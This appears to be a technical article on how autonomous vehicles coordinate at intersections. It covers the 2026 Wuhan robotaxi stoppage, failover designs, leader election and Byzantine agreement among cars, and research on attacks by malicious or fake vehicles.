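Press reports suggest that about 100 cars stopped, but their figures differ. Reuters (2026) quoted a traffic officer who said in a video that at least 100 were affected. Internet Info Agency (2026) gave a figure of up to 100, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 put it at 80 to 100 in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a look back at the stoppage after a hundred days. The official statement, as quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), gave no number.

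According to 凤凰网, several drivers hit the stationary cars from behind, and one passenger was stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that videos of rear-end collisions also circulated online.

The most likely cause is a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers. 凤凰网 reported that this triggered a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the fallback for when a self-driving car cannot continue normally. In this case, the cars stopped where they were. One passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault. A later 凤凰网 report, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), described the cause as a fault in the cloud system. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings, but FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

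A car would stop receiving messages whether the network or the cloud system failed, but a second mobile network would help only if the network had failed.

Stopping in place can be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but on an urban expressway each stopped car is an obstacle in fast traffic, and 100 of them can block much of a city. Dresner and Stone's simulation started with a single broken-down car and assumed that all the others worked. In Wuhan, many cars that shared a service stopped on the same evening. If every car at a signal-free intersection depends on one cloud coordinator, that intersection and all the others that use the coordinator could fail in the same way.

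### How regulators responded

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules in April 2026 that require self-driving car companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, California DMV, 2026). Local officials can declare an emergency zone electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report when cars become immobilised. The parts on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

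Three days later, Waymo cars added to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for new standards for self-driving cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

The two-minute rule works only if the company can reach its cars and the cars can move. A car that has lost its connection cannot receive an order to leave, and a car stuck behind another robotaxi cannot carry the order out. In the blackout, a rule about answering calls would have helped dispatchers but would not have cleared the backlog of requests from the cars.

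China's response deals more directly with lost connections. Drafters completed the text of a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving on 16 June 2026 and submitted it for approval. According to 凤凰网, the standard requires a car to carry out a reasonable control strategy using its own on-board system when communication is unstable or remote help fails, and forbids it from leaving the problem to remote staff. If stopping in a traffic lane counts as reasonable, the cars in Wuhan might have complied.

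Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum requirement for what a car does when it can't continue driving. In his view, a car may not deserve to be called level 4, the level at which it needs no human to take over, if it pauses in an active lane to wait for help in a way a human driver would not.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan on 1 April. In July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that robotaxi authorisations were back in force in China after a suspension of several months. By early August, Apollo Go was again taking passengers in three districts of Wuhan.

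Waymo has changed its system so that staff get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This makes the cars less dependent on remote staff but removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution.

### Backup coordinators

The simplest protection against a silent coordinator is a second one. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at once for only about 32 seconds a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a single machine. But if one failure in ten affects both, the intersection has no coordinator for about 53 minutes a year, 100 times as long. A shared power supply or a bug in shared software could easily have this effect. In a blackout like San Francisco's, a backup in the same roadside cabinet would need its own battery.

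A backup also needs an up-to-date copy of the reservations. Otherwise, it will make the same mistake as a coordinator that restarted and lost its record. The main machine can prevent this by copying each reservation to the backup before confirming it to the car.

The link between the two machines may also break while both still work. The backup may then treat the main machine as failed and start granting reservations while the main machine continues to grant them. Each keeps its own record, so they can give the same tile to different cars for the same time.

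The main machine could stop granting reservations whenever it cannot reach the backup, but then a failure of the backup would stop the main machine too. Three machines avoid this, because any two that can communicate may carry on and a machine on its own must stop. If the machines fail independently, at least two are down at the same time for about a minute and a half a year. Three machines can also compare their answers and send a Confirm only when two agree. This protects against a fault in one machine, but not against a bug or a false position report that affects all three. The comparison also adds to the delay before a car gets a reply.

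### Reverting to an all-way stop

Cars could instead treat the intersection as an all-way stop, without the coordinator. This needs no extra machines, and drivers already do it when traffic lights fail. It restores liveness, but it is slow.

With one lane in each direction, Dresner and Stone's reservation system handled about one car a second. Under the protocol of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, which works much like an all-way stop in heavy traffic, queues began to build at about 0.4 cars a second. If the coordinator failed while one car was arriving each second, and cars switched to this protocol, the queues would grow by about 36 cars a minute. This is a rough estimate because the two simulations used different settings. A long outage at rush hour would still block the surrounding streets, though a short one at night would hardly matter.

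The cars also have to know when to switch from reservations to taking turns. A car that gets no reply cannot tell whether the coordinator or its own radio has failed. If the coordinator has failed, the car can safely take its turn once the cars with reservations have crossed. But if only its radio has failed, other cars are still crossing on reservations and ignoring their sensors, so taking a turn would put it in their path.

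A roadside lamp that stays lit while the coordinator is working could help, because a car with a dead radio could see it and know to wait or call for help. In the version of Dresner and Stone's system that also serves human drivers, the coordinator already turns physical lights red after a crash. The lamp can also fail, so cars that find it dark should wait until the last possible reservation has expired, then cross slowly with their sensors on.

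The San Francisco case shows another way this fallback can fail. Waymo's cars had a rule for dark signals, but some needed confirmation from a remote employee before applying it. The fallback therefore depended on a service that was likely to be overloaded when signals went dark. Companies can look for such problems before an emergency. SFMTA has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road.

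### Changing schemes while cars are moving

A more ambitious design would switch between forms of coordination as conditions change. Mariani and colleagues suggest that cars could negotiate directly in light traffic and let an intersection manager decide in heavy traffic, because negotiation among many cars takes too long and can drive up bids in auctions.

If the manager fails at rush hour, the cars have to start negotiating among themselves when traffic is heaviest, which is when Mariani and colleagues expect negotiation to work worst. A fallback therefore has to cope with heavy traffic, or at least keep some cars moving until the manager recovers. Limiting how many cars can approach the intersection would help, but someone would have to direct the others elsewhere.

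Mariani and colleagues also ask who decides when to change, how a group of cars can agree to it, and who starts a new manager if one is needed. They don't have answers, but suggest looking at research on how robots and people hand decisions to each other. The cars could elect one of themselves as a temporary coordinator, but they would still have to agree on which one.

Switching only some of the cars to an all-way stop could be worse than switching none. If half the cars conclude that the coordinator has failed and switch while the others still cross on reservations, a car that has stopped and waited its turn may pull out in front of one that is travelling at 20 metres per second and ignoring its sensors. To prevent this, the cars have to agree on exactly when the new rules begin, possibly over the same radio link whose failure made the change necessary.

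## Whether cars can agree without a coordinator when messages are lost or false

Two honest cars can fail to agree on when to change the rules if the radio link between them sometimes loses messages. Adding cars adds links that can lose messages, and some of the cars may be lying.

### Two cars and one unreliable link

Suppose cars A and B need to switch to all-way-stop rules at the same moment. A proposes a time but can't tell whether the message arrived, so it should not switch until B confirms. B confirms but can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, so it can't be sure that A will switch. If A acknowledges the confirmation, A can't be sure that B will switch. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture.

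Sending more messages can't guarantee that the cars agree if any message can be lost. Suppose a protocol always brought both cars to the same decision, however many messages went missing, and consider an exchange after which both switch. The car that sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so it switches either way. The other car must then switch even without that message, because the protocol never lets the two disagree, so the last message was unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message in turn, so the cars would switch even if they had not communicated at all.

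Letting the cars choose partly at random reduces the chance of disagreement only slowly as they exchange more messages. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction* (2014) cites a known limit that a protocol with r rounds of messages has at least a 1/(r + 1) chance of ending in disagreement. That is at least 10% after nine rounds and 1% after 99 rounds, which would take about ten seconds at ten messages a second. The limit applies to the worst possible pattern of losses, and ordinary interference is usually less harmful. Because disagreement can't be ruled out, the paper studies how long it can last.

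### Waiting when in doubt

Crossing an intersection is easier than the generals' task because the two cars do not have to do the same thing. They lose time if both wait, but they crash only if both go. A protocol can therefore be safe even if the cars can't be certain they agree, as long as every misunderstanding makes a car wait.

For example, suppose B has the right of way but is willing to let A go first. B sends a message saying so and stays where it is until its sensors show that A has crossed. A enters only if it receives the message. If the message is lost, both wait and B sends it again. Lost messages cannot put both cars in the intersection at once, because B commits to waiting before it sends anything.

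Lost messages delay the cars. At ten messages a second, B needs two attempts on average, or about 0.2 seconds, if the link loses half the messages. If the link loses 90%, B needs ten attempts on average, or one second. If the link fails completely, both cars wait forever.

B cannot give up after five seconds and go, because A may have received the latest message a moment earlier. Instead, B can put an expiry time in the message. A may enter only before that time, and B may go once the time has passed and the intersection is clear. This requires synchronised clocks, and A still has to wait for a gap or a working link.

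### Electing a leader

With many cars, pairwise promises become cumbersome. The cars can instead elect one of themselves to act as a temporary traffic light, an idea known as a virtual traffic light. Zhang, Schmutz and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual Traffic Lights*, built a prototype that works in five steps:

1. Cars detect conflicting traffic from the position messages that all of them broadcast.
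2. If there is no leader, they elect one.
3. The leader broadcasts red for its own road and green for the crossing road, so it stays at the intersection while it is in charge.
4. When its time is up, it hands over to a car on the road that is about to get red.
5. If no conflicting traffic remains, it gives itself green and stops broadcasting.

Zhang and colleagues drove two cars around an empty car park at 10 miles per hour, treating the corners as intersections. Each car finished over 22% sooner than with stop signs. At a real intersection with houses and trees in the way, parked cars received each other's messages about ten times a second from 76 metres, but only about once a second from 91. A car in city traffic covers 76 metres in a few seconds, so the cars have limited time to hold an election. The driving test did not examine what happens when an election goes wrong.

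*A Networking Perspective on Self-Organizing Intersection Management* (Sommer, Hagenauer and Dressler) describes how cars can elect a leader. A car that comes within 100 metres of the intersection and finds no leader broadcasts its distance from the intersection and an election number. Other cars reply with their distances. After three seconds, the first car names the closest car as leader, using identification numbers to break ties. If two elections overlap, the cars join the one with the higher number. The leader reviews the lights every 30 seconds and gives green to the lane with the most cars, except that its own lane always starts on red. A car on a quiet side road could wait indefinitely under this rule, a problem Sommer and colleagues planned to fix later.

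Lost messages can produce two leaders. If a building blocks the leader's broadcasts, cars on the crossing road may elect a second leader, and each leader will give green to the other's road. Lost messages can also leave the intersection without a leader. If a leader drives away and its handover message is lost, the remaining cars may wait for its instructions until they notice the silence and start another election.

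In the simulations of Sommer and colleagues, more than one leader was active during fewer than 1% of crossings at simple, open intersections, but during up to 23% on a realistic map of the streets around a university campus in Innsbruck. Replacing the election with a perfect one shortened trips by at most 5%, because most duplicate leaders lasted only briefly or were too far away to interfere. Travel time is a poor measure of danger, though, because conflicting green lights that last a second could cause a crash while barely changing the average trip.

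*Leader selection in Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks* (Zhang, Jacquemot and colleagues, 2019) describes a different procedure that finds a new leader faster. Every car starts by nominating itself, then passes on the best nomination it has heard until only one is left. The winner keeps broadcasting, and if its messages stop, every car nominates itself again. A better candidate that arrives later does not replace a working leader, since each change creates a gap in leadership.

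In 100 simulated runs of three minutes each, all the cars recognised the same leader 97% to 98% of the time, which left about four or five seconds per run without agreement. They took about half a second on average to agree on a new leader, and less than a second at worst. The simulated intersection also had an ordinary traffic light, so the gaps in agreement put nobody at risk. With only a virtual light, the cars would have to treat a missing signal as a red light.

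The survey *Unconventional Arterial Intersection Designs under Connected and Automated Vehicle Environment* (2018) called guaranteeing exactly one leader a major barrier to virtual traffic lights.

### How often an election splits the cars

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and their partners have calculated how likely cars are to disagree when messages are lost. In *On reliability analysis of leader election protocols for virtual traffic lights*, Fathollah Nejad Asl, Villani and colleagues (2013) found that this chance depends on the number of cars, the number of message rounds, the share of messages lost and the rule each car uses to decide.

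*Reliability Analysis of Consensus in Cooperative Transport Systems* (Villani, Fathollahnejad and colleagues, 2013) describes a procedure in which each car proposes a value, such as its suitability as leader. In every round, each car broadcasts the highest value it has received and a list of the cars whose proposals have reached it, directly or through others. After the last round, a car accepts the highest proposal if its list is complete and aborts otherwise. No car can accept the wrong leader, because a car with a complete list has always received the highest proposal. But some cars may accept the leader while others abort.

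The two-car case is easy to work out. If the radio loses each message with probability Q, independently, a car misses all R of the other's messages with probability Q^R. The cars disagree when exactly one of them does, which has probability

2 × Q^R × (1 − Q^R).

| Messages lost | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 71% | 41% | 50% | 38% |
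| 84% | 27% | 42% | 50% |

Extra rounds of messages greatly reduce the chance of disagreement when the link is fairly good. The worst-case chance stays at 50% but occurs at a higher rate of message loss. Villani and colleagues found much the same with three to five cars and two to four rounds, but adding cars raised the worst-case chance of disagreement, up to 80% for five cars.

Like a partial switch to all-way-stop rules, a split is dangerous unless the cars that abort stop and wait.

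The decision rule above is optimistic because a car with a complete list assumes that the others have complete lists too. The group also studied a pessimistic rule, which makes cars more reluctant to accept. According to *On probabilistic analysis of disagreement in synchronous consensus protocols* (Fathollah Nejad Asl, Villani and colleagues, 2014), the optimistic rule causes less disagreement until message loss reaches a threshold between 30% and 70%, depending on the set-up, but its worst-case disagreement is generally higher. *Probabilistic Analysis of a 1-of-n Selection Algorithm* (Fathollah Nejad Asl, Villani and colleagues) describes a compromise rule with a lower worst case than either in most configurations.

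### Falling back on sensors

*Aiding Autonomous Vehicles with Fault-tolerant V2V Communication* (Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou, 2017) describes a protocol that has no leader and limits how long the cars can disagree. The front car in each lane broadcasts an ENTER message with its lane, its exit and its expected arrival time. When it has received an ENTER from every competing car, it sends an acknowledgement. Once it also has an acknowledgement from each of them, it can conclude that all the cars hold the same information, and it applies a shared rule. Cars whose paths do not conflict go ahead. Otherwise, the car expected to arrive first goes, and the others slow down just enough to avoid it.

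Each car counts the rounds in which an expected message fails to arrive. If the count exceeds a limit F, the car stops transmitting and relies on its sensors. The other cars then stop receiving its messages, exceed their own limits and do the same.

The last acknowledgement can still be lost, as in the two generals' problem, so one car may act on a complete set of messages while another is missing one. But the cars can be in different modes for at most 2F + 2 rounds. Savic and colleagues argue that the cars can avoid a collision if F is small enough for their speed and braking. They did not simulate collisions, and they concede that driving by sensors alone is not guaranteed to be safe either.

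Agreement takes three rounds, or 0.3 seconds, if every message arrives. One or two consecutive losses raise that to five rounds, and three raise it to seven. To estimate typical losses, Savic and colleagues used radio measurements that other researchers had made with General Motors cars. According to the fitted curves, about 12% of messages are lost at 200 metres in open country and 23% among obstacles such as tunnels and bridges. At 400 metres, the figures are 22% and 41%.

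With F set at 15, the cars could use radio in at least 95% of cases, even when one lost message made the next loss more likely. Cars could then be in different modes for 3.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 44 metres. Raising F to 30 keeps more cars on the faster radio method but extends that period to 6.2 seconds.

Savic and colleagues assume that every transmission succeeds at the sender's end and that no car lies.

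### When some cars lie

In a Byzantine fault, a participant may behave in any way, including telling different cars different things. Suppose A and B are honest, but C tells A that it will wait and tells B that it will go. When A and B share what they heard, B reports that C said "go". A can't tell whether C told them different things or B is lying about C, and B has the same problem. One liar among three cars can therefore prevent agreement. This can happen even on a shared radio channel, because C can time its two messages so that one car is likely to miss one of them.

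Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are liars. Four cars can tolerate one liar if every decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two cars, and at least one of those is honest. An honest car votes for only one crossing order, so two conflicting orders cannot both get three votes. If the liar stays silent, the three honest cars can still decide.

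Ten cars can tolerate three liars if a decision needs seven votes. Any two sets of seven cars share at least four, so at least one of the shared cars is honest. Five or six cars can tolerate only one liar.

Digital signatures let a car prove what another car sent. In the three-car example, A and B could exchange C's signed statements and see that they conflict. Signatures reduce the number of cars needed only if messages arrive by a known deadline. Without a deadline, A can't wait indefinitely for B's evidence, because B might be malicious and never send it.

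| Conditions | Cars needed for f liars | One liar | Three liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive on time, no signatures | 3f + 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Messages may be late, with or without signatures | 3f + 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Messages arrive on time, with signatures | 2f + 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Messages may be late, but secure hardware stops a car from signing conflicting statements | 2f + 1 | 3 | 7 |

If the cars only need to agree on what one particular car said, signatures and a deadline are enough, however many of them lie. The larger numbers in the table apply when the group must also adopt any preference that all the honest cars share. If messages can be delayed without limit, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision, even if the only possible fault is one car's computer crashing.

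A protocol that relies on signatures and a deadline can fail on the road because messages may miss the deadline. If a truck blocks the link for longer than the protocol allows, two honest cars may reach different decisions. A protocol designed for late messages stays safe, but the cars have to wait.

The quiet intersections that best suit coordination among cars may have only two or three cars, too few to outvote even one liar under the ordinary bound. Reaching agreement also does not show which car lied or guarantee that the agreed statement is true.

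Researchers have begun to test these protocols for vehicle radio. *Application of Consensus Protocols to Vehicular Communications* compares four of them for negotiating manoeuvres, including Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), a standard protocol built on the 3f + 1 bound. *Distributed Consensus Network* (2025) calculates the reliability of PBFT and other protocols when links and participants fail with given probabilities, an approach that suits a lossy radio channel better than assuming a fixed number of faults.

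### Who is at the intersection?

Voting works only if the cars know how many voters there are. Suppose eight cars approach an intersection, four on each side of a building that blocks their signals. Each group concludes that only four cars are present, collects three votes and gives itself the right of way, so the two groups conflict even though no car has lied. If the cars had known there were eight of them, each decision would have needed six votes, and both groups would have waited.

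Overestimating the number of cars is safer than underestimating it. In *On the Probability of Unsafe Disagreement in Group Formation Algorithms* (Fathollah Nejad Asl, Pathan and Karlsson, 2016), each car had an independent estimate of how many others were trying to join the group. The estimate could come from cameras or roadside sensors, and unsafe disagreement occurred only when it was too low. *A Probabilistic Analysis of a Leader Election Protocol for Virtual Traffic Lights* (Fathollah Nejad Asl, Barbosa and Karlsson, 2017) found that even unreliable estimates made a successful leader election more likely.

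The group's membership also has to stay fixed while the cars decide. Savic and colleagues propose that competing cars switch on a special light that cameras can detect, so that newly arriving cars wait until at least one of the competing cars has crossed. *Specification, Implementation and Verification of Dynamic Group Membership for Vehicle Coordination* (Asplund, Lövhall and Villani, 2017) sets out criteria for judging whether a car's view of the group is correct as members come and go.

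An attacker can inflate the count by posing as several cars. Mendonça, Bayrami Asl and colleagues counter this in *Confirmed-Location Group Membership for Intrusion-Resilient Cooperative Maneuvers* by counting occupied places on the road instead of claimed identities. Every car contains a "trust anchor", a small protected system that they assume attackers cannot corrupt. The trust anchor measures and signs the car's position, and it can drive the car along an approved path or stop it.

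The cars form a group as they approach:

1. When a car sees another that has no group leave a 50-metre zone on the approach, it broadcasts a message closing the group, with its own signed location and a random number.
2. Every car in the zone replies with its intended exit and its own signed location.
3. After a fixed wait, the cars discard late or invalid replies and remove any cars whose positions overlap, since two cars cannot occupy the same place.
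4. They sort the rest by lane and distance, and calculate how many liars to allow for.

The calculation includes lying cars that may have hidden by not replying. Under the ordinary bound, the cars assume that fewer than one-third of the counted cars are lying, so they allow for up to three liars among ten cars and five among sixteen. The voting group then agrees on a crossing schedule, and each car's trust anchor stops the car before the intersection unless it has a valid certificate for that schedule.

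In 100 simulated runs with 8 to 16 cars, the procedure added less than 15% to the time needed to cross, and less than 6% to the combined time for approaching and crossing. Tolerating more cars that send false messages takes much more radio traffic. With 16 cars, the agreement phase used 0.6 megabits per second in total to tolerate one such car, 8 for three, 30 for five and 77 for seven. Tolerating seven relies on secure hardware or a deadline. The simulated radio standard carries at most 27 megabits per second, so the traffic for five or seven would not fit on one shared channel if these totals count each broadcast only once. Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic for seven could saturate the network.

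The scheme also assumes that at least four cars are present under the ordinary bound, and that enough cars in the closing lane can see the car that leaves the zone. Mendonça and colleagues leave sparse traffic to future work. The trust anchors need precise positions that an attacker can't falsify, and obtaining these is an unsolved problem for civilian cars.

### Ignoring extreme values

Cars can agree on a number, such as a common position or speed, without voting. In resilient consensus, each car repeatedly adjusts its own value towards those its neighbours report, ignoring the f highest and f lowest in case they are false.

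In *Resilient Coordinated Movement of Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Safi, Dibaji and Pirani (2019) simulated four honest cars and one malicious car that were supposed to draw level in parallel lanes. Some of the cars had no link to each other. Two honest cars started near the back and two further ahead. The malicious car kept switching between reporting two false positions, one near each pair. The honest cars updated at different moments, so the rear pair always received one position and the front pair always received the other. Each pair stayed near the false position it received, and the group split in two.

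The split still occurred when one pair had its own sensors. The malicious car drove close to that pair and sent false messages to the other pair. When the researchers linked every car to every other car, the honest cars came together in both tests.

Let f be the number of malicious cars. Safi and colleagues prove that the cars are guaranteed to agree if, for any two separate groups of cars, at least one car in either group receives messages from 2f + 1 cars outside its own group. This is possible only with at least 4f + 1 cars, so tolerating one malicious car takes five cars and tolerating three takes 13, compared with four and 10 for voting.

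The simulated cars had no crossing traffic, so the split only kept them from lining up. At an intersection, links are most likely to be missing between cars on crossing roads, where buildings block the signal, and these cars must not enter at the same time.

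## What a malicious car or a hijacked coordinator can do

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of confusion that lost messages cause by accident, and can choose when it happens. The aim may be a collision, a traffic jam or just a quicker crossing. An attacker who wants a collision needs to succeed only once, but one who wants a quicker crossing needs traffic to keep moving and nobody to notice.

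The harm also depends on where the attacker gets in. Attackers might control a real car, invent cars that do not exist, interfere with the radio channel, take over the coordinator, or break into the authority that issues cryptographic keys to cars.

Digital signatures stop only some of these attacks. *SECREDAS* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which each car receives keys and a certificate from a trusted authority, stores the keys in tamper-resistant hardware and signs every message. The signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but not that the message is true. In one of the paper's examples, a bag of ice close to a car's sensors could make the car send a validly signed warning of a slippery road in midsummer. Messages about planned manoeuvres have the same weakness, since the security requirements that *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination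 Service* (2022) lists for them also cover the sender's identity and the message's integrity.

### One dishonest car

In every design, a car can ignore its slot and drive into the others. The table shows what else one dishonest car could do and what happens if an attacker blocks the radio channel.

| Design | One dishonest car | Blocked radio channel |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator grants reservations | Wastes space, holds up a lane or claims false priority | Cars without reservations stop |
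| Coordinator assigns speeds | Can cause a collision by misreporting its position | Cars without instructions stop |
| Cars broadcast claims | Forces every moving car to give way by pretending to have stopped | Cars may collide |
| Cars elect a leader | As leader, can give green to both roads | Cars may have two leaders or none |
| Cars vote | Causes delay only, if liars are under a third of the group | Cars wait |
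| Cars use sensors only | Gains priority by approaching fast | No effect |

Under Dresner and Stone's reservation system, a car that books tiles and never arrives leaves them empty, which delays other cars but doesn't endanger them. It could do more harm by claiming to be at the front of a lane. The coordinator turns away cars queuing behind one it has rejected, so a car that falsely claimed the front position and never got a reservation could hold up the whole lane. A car that falsely marked itself as an emergency vehicle would have its lane cleared while the coordinator refused new reservations to cars in other lanes.

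A false position is more dangerous when the coordinator assigns speeds, because it uses each car's report to decide when the others can cross. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second reports that it is 30 metres further back than it really is, it will reach the crossing point two seconds early, which is longer than the 1.6-second gap in the earlier example from Khayatian's scheme. His later design, with wider gaps, protects against one such car but not two.

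In an auction, the same car could also place false bids. An elected leader has a coordinator's powers while it holds the post, so a malicious one could show green to both roads.

A car that deliberately stopped in the middle of the intersection could cause the kind of pile-up that Dresner and Stone simulated for breakdowns. By their figures for the three-lane intersection, an attacker who also blocked the coordinator's alarm would nearly double the number of crashed cars, even if the coordinator immediately stopped granting reservations. An attacker could do more damage by choosing where to stop, since the simulated cars stopped at random points.

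Blocking the radio usually causes a queue, because most of these designs make a car wait if it hears nothing. The exception is the protocol of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, in which a car goes ahead if it hears no conflicting claim, so heavy message loss led to collisions in their simulations.

Keijzer, Jarmolowitz and Ferrari (2021), in *Detection of Cyber-Attacks in Collaborative Intersection Control*, simulated an attack on a single radio link. Two cars approached an intersection on crossing roads, the leader 40 metres away at 8 metres per second and the follower 50 metres away at 10 metres per second. The leader kept a steady speed, but from 0.5 seconds the follower received false data about the leader's planned acceleration. The follower drew closer, entered the intersection before the leader had left and hit it at 4.8 seconds. Apart from ordinary sensor noise, the follower's measurements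 of the leader's position and speed were accurate throughout. Its controller combined them with the false data and had no separate rule to brake when the gap became too small.

Much of the latest research on false messages concerns platoons, in which cars follow one another closely in one lane. *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (2025) calls platooning particularly vulnerable because the cars depend on shared data to keep such short distances. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates false information sent to one car or to whole platoons. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti, 2026) presents a controller that guarantees no rear-end collisions even if nobody detects the attack, but this guarantee does not cover collisions with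 a car arriving from the side.

### Cars that wrongly claim priority

A car can also cheat without sending anything, by driving as if it had the right of way. Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, simulated four cars, one from each direction, that could see one another's exact positions and turn signals. Every tenth of a second, each car predicted what the others would do and chose its own acceleration. The cars were of four kinds:

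- Law-abiding cars followed Japanese right-of-way rules.
- Pushy cars first assumed that they had priority but backed down if the others' behaviour contradicted this.
- Selfish cars always assumed that they had priority, though they still tried to avoid a crash.
- Random cars picked an acceleration at random at every step.

The table shows results from 1,000 runs for each mix of cars. The cars were already moving when the simulation began. Congestion means that at least two cars with crossing paths were in the intersection at the same time.

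| Cars | Runs with a collision | Runs with congestion | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four law-abiding | 0% | 0.5% | 5.5 s |
| Three law-abiding, one selfish | 0% | 1.4% | 5.1 s |
| Four pushy | 0% | 9.4% | 5.6 s |
| Three pushy, one random | 1.1% | 14.3% | 7.6 s |

The selfish car caused no collisions, and average crossing times fell. Part of the drop came from its higher starting speed, but times also fell slightly when all four cars started from rest. Pruekprasert and colleagues suggest that the selfish car forces its way through first, which leaves only three cars to sort out an order. If so, the selfish car benefits from cheating, and the law-abiding cars prevent collisions by giving way. With four pushy cars, congestion was almost 20 times as common as among law-abiding cars, which suggests what could happen if everyone cheated.

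At a collision rate of 1.1% of runs, a car that drove at random and met three others at each of ten intersections a day would be in or cause a collision about every nine days.

The simulated cars could also brake at 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity. A car travelling at 16.7 metres per second (60 km/h) would then stop in less than 3 metres, while a real car braking hard at 8 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres. The simulated cars may therefore have avoided collisions with selfish cars only because they could brake much harder than any ordinary car.

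### Cars that do not exist

In a Sybil attack, one device poses as several cars. In 2023, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues simulated such attacks, along with interference and false data, at merging roads, signal-free intersections and roundabouts in *Evaluations of Cyberattacks on Cooperative Control of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. In the schemes they tested, each car calculates its own speed, but a roadside computer lists the cars in order of arrival and tells each one which others it must keep clear of. A fake car on the list therefore gets a turn just as a real one does.

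Ahmad and colleagues model three kinds of attacker. The first knows nothing about the system and sends arbitrary data. The second knows the rules and gives its fake cars plausible movements, so simple checks do not expose them. The third wants to do as much damage as possible before anyone notices, so its fake cars may break the rules. Their follow-up, *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023), reports that the earlier study showed traffic jams spreading across several roads and, in the worst case, accidents.

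One fake car can cause a jam. Suppose it joins the list 200 metres from the intersection and reports a speed of 2 metres per second, so it will take 100 seconds to arrive. If a real car arrives every second and half of them have paths that cross the fake car's, about 50 cars will have to slow down or stop for nothing, along with any cars stuck behind them.

Fake cars also undermine voting. If one attacker poses as four cars alongside six honest ones, the group appears to have ten cars, and four of them are liars when a group of ten can tolerate only three. Certificates make this harder, since each fake car needs a valid one. But some plans give each car many short-lived certificates to stop people from tracking drivers, and a hijacked car might use several at once.

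Ahmad and colleagues found that the schemes they tested have another weakness because they assume the network never loses or delays messages. The safety guarantee requires each car to have current data about the cars it must avoid, so an attacker could remove the guarantee just by delaying messages.

*Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2024) considers a subtler attack, adding a small bias to cars' reported positions or to the data the coordinator returns. If the bias is no larger than normal sensor noise, checks for bad data will not catch it. Both follow-ups also assume that attackers will not crash into other cars, because they would suffer losses themselves. Someone who has hijacked another person's car does not have that reason to avoid a crash.

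### One false report at a traffic signal

The most detailed measurements of the harm one car can do come from a system that still uses traffic lights. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues studied I-SIG, which the US Department of Transportation sponsored. I-SIG collects the positions and speeds of cars that have radios and sets the lights to minimise total delay. In tests at real intersections in Arizona and California, it had cut delay by 26.6%.

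Chen and colleagues assumed the attacker controlled one car, perhaps parked at a nearby petrol station. The car used its true identity and valid signatures, and lied only about its position and speed. They first tried every possible lie against 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, with about 100 cars in each. The most effective lie increased delay in 99.9% of snapshots, by 68.1% on average. This made traffic 23.4% worse than it would have been without the system.

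A single car has this much influence because the roadside computers are slow. I-SIG must plan the lights within about five to seven seconds, so by default it plans only two stages ahead and gives each direction one turn. If a car reports that it will arrive very late, the system keeps the light green for it while everyone else waits. With five stages, the system could serve the late car in a later turn, and the average increase in delay from the attack fell to 11.5%.

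Planning further ahead helped much less when some cars had no radios. I-SIG then has to estimate where those cars are. If one car reports that it has stopped far back in a lane, I-SIG assumes that a queue of cars without radios fills the lane ahead of that car.

Chen and colleagues then simulated an hour of continuous attack on a real intersection, using traffic they had filmed and counted. The table shows how much total delay increased.

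| Cars with radios | Two stages ahead (default) | Five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

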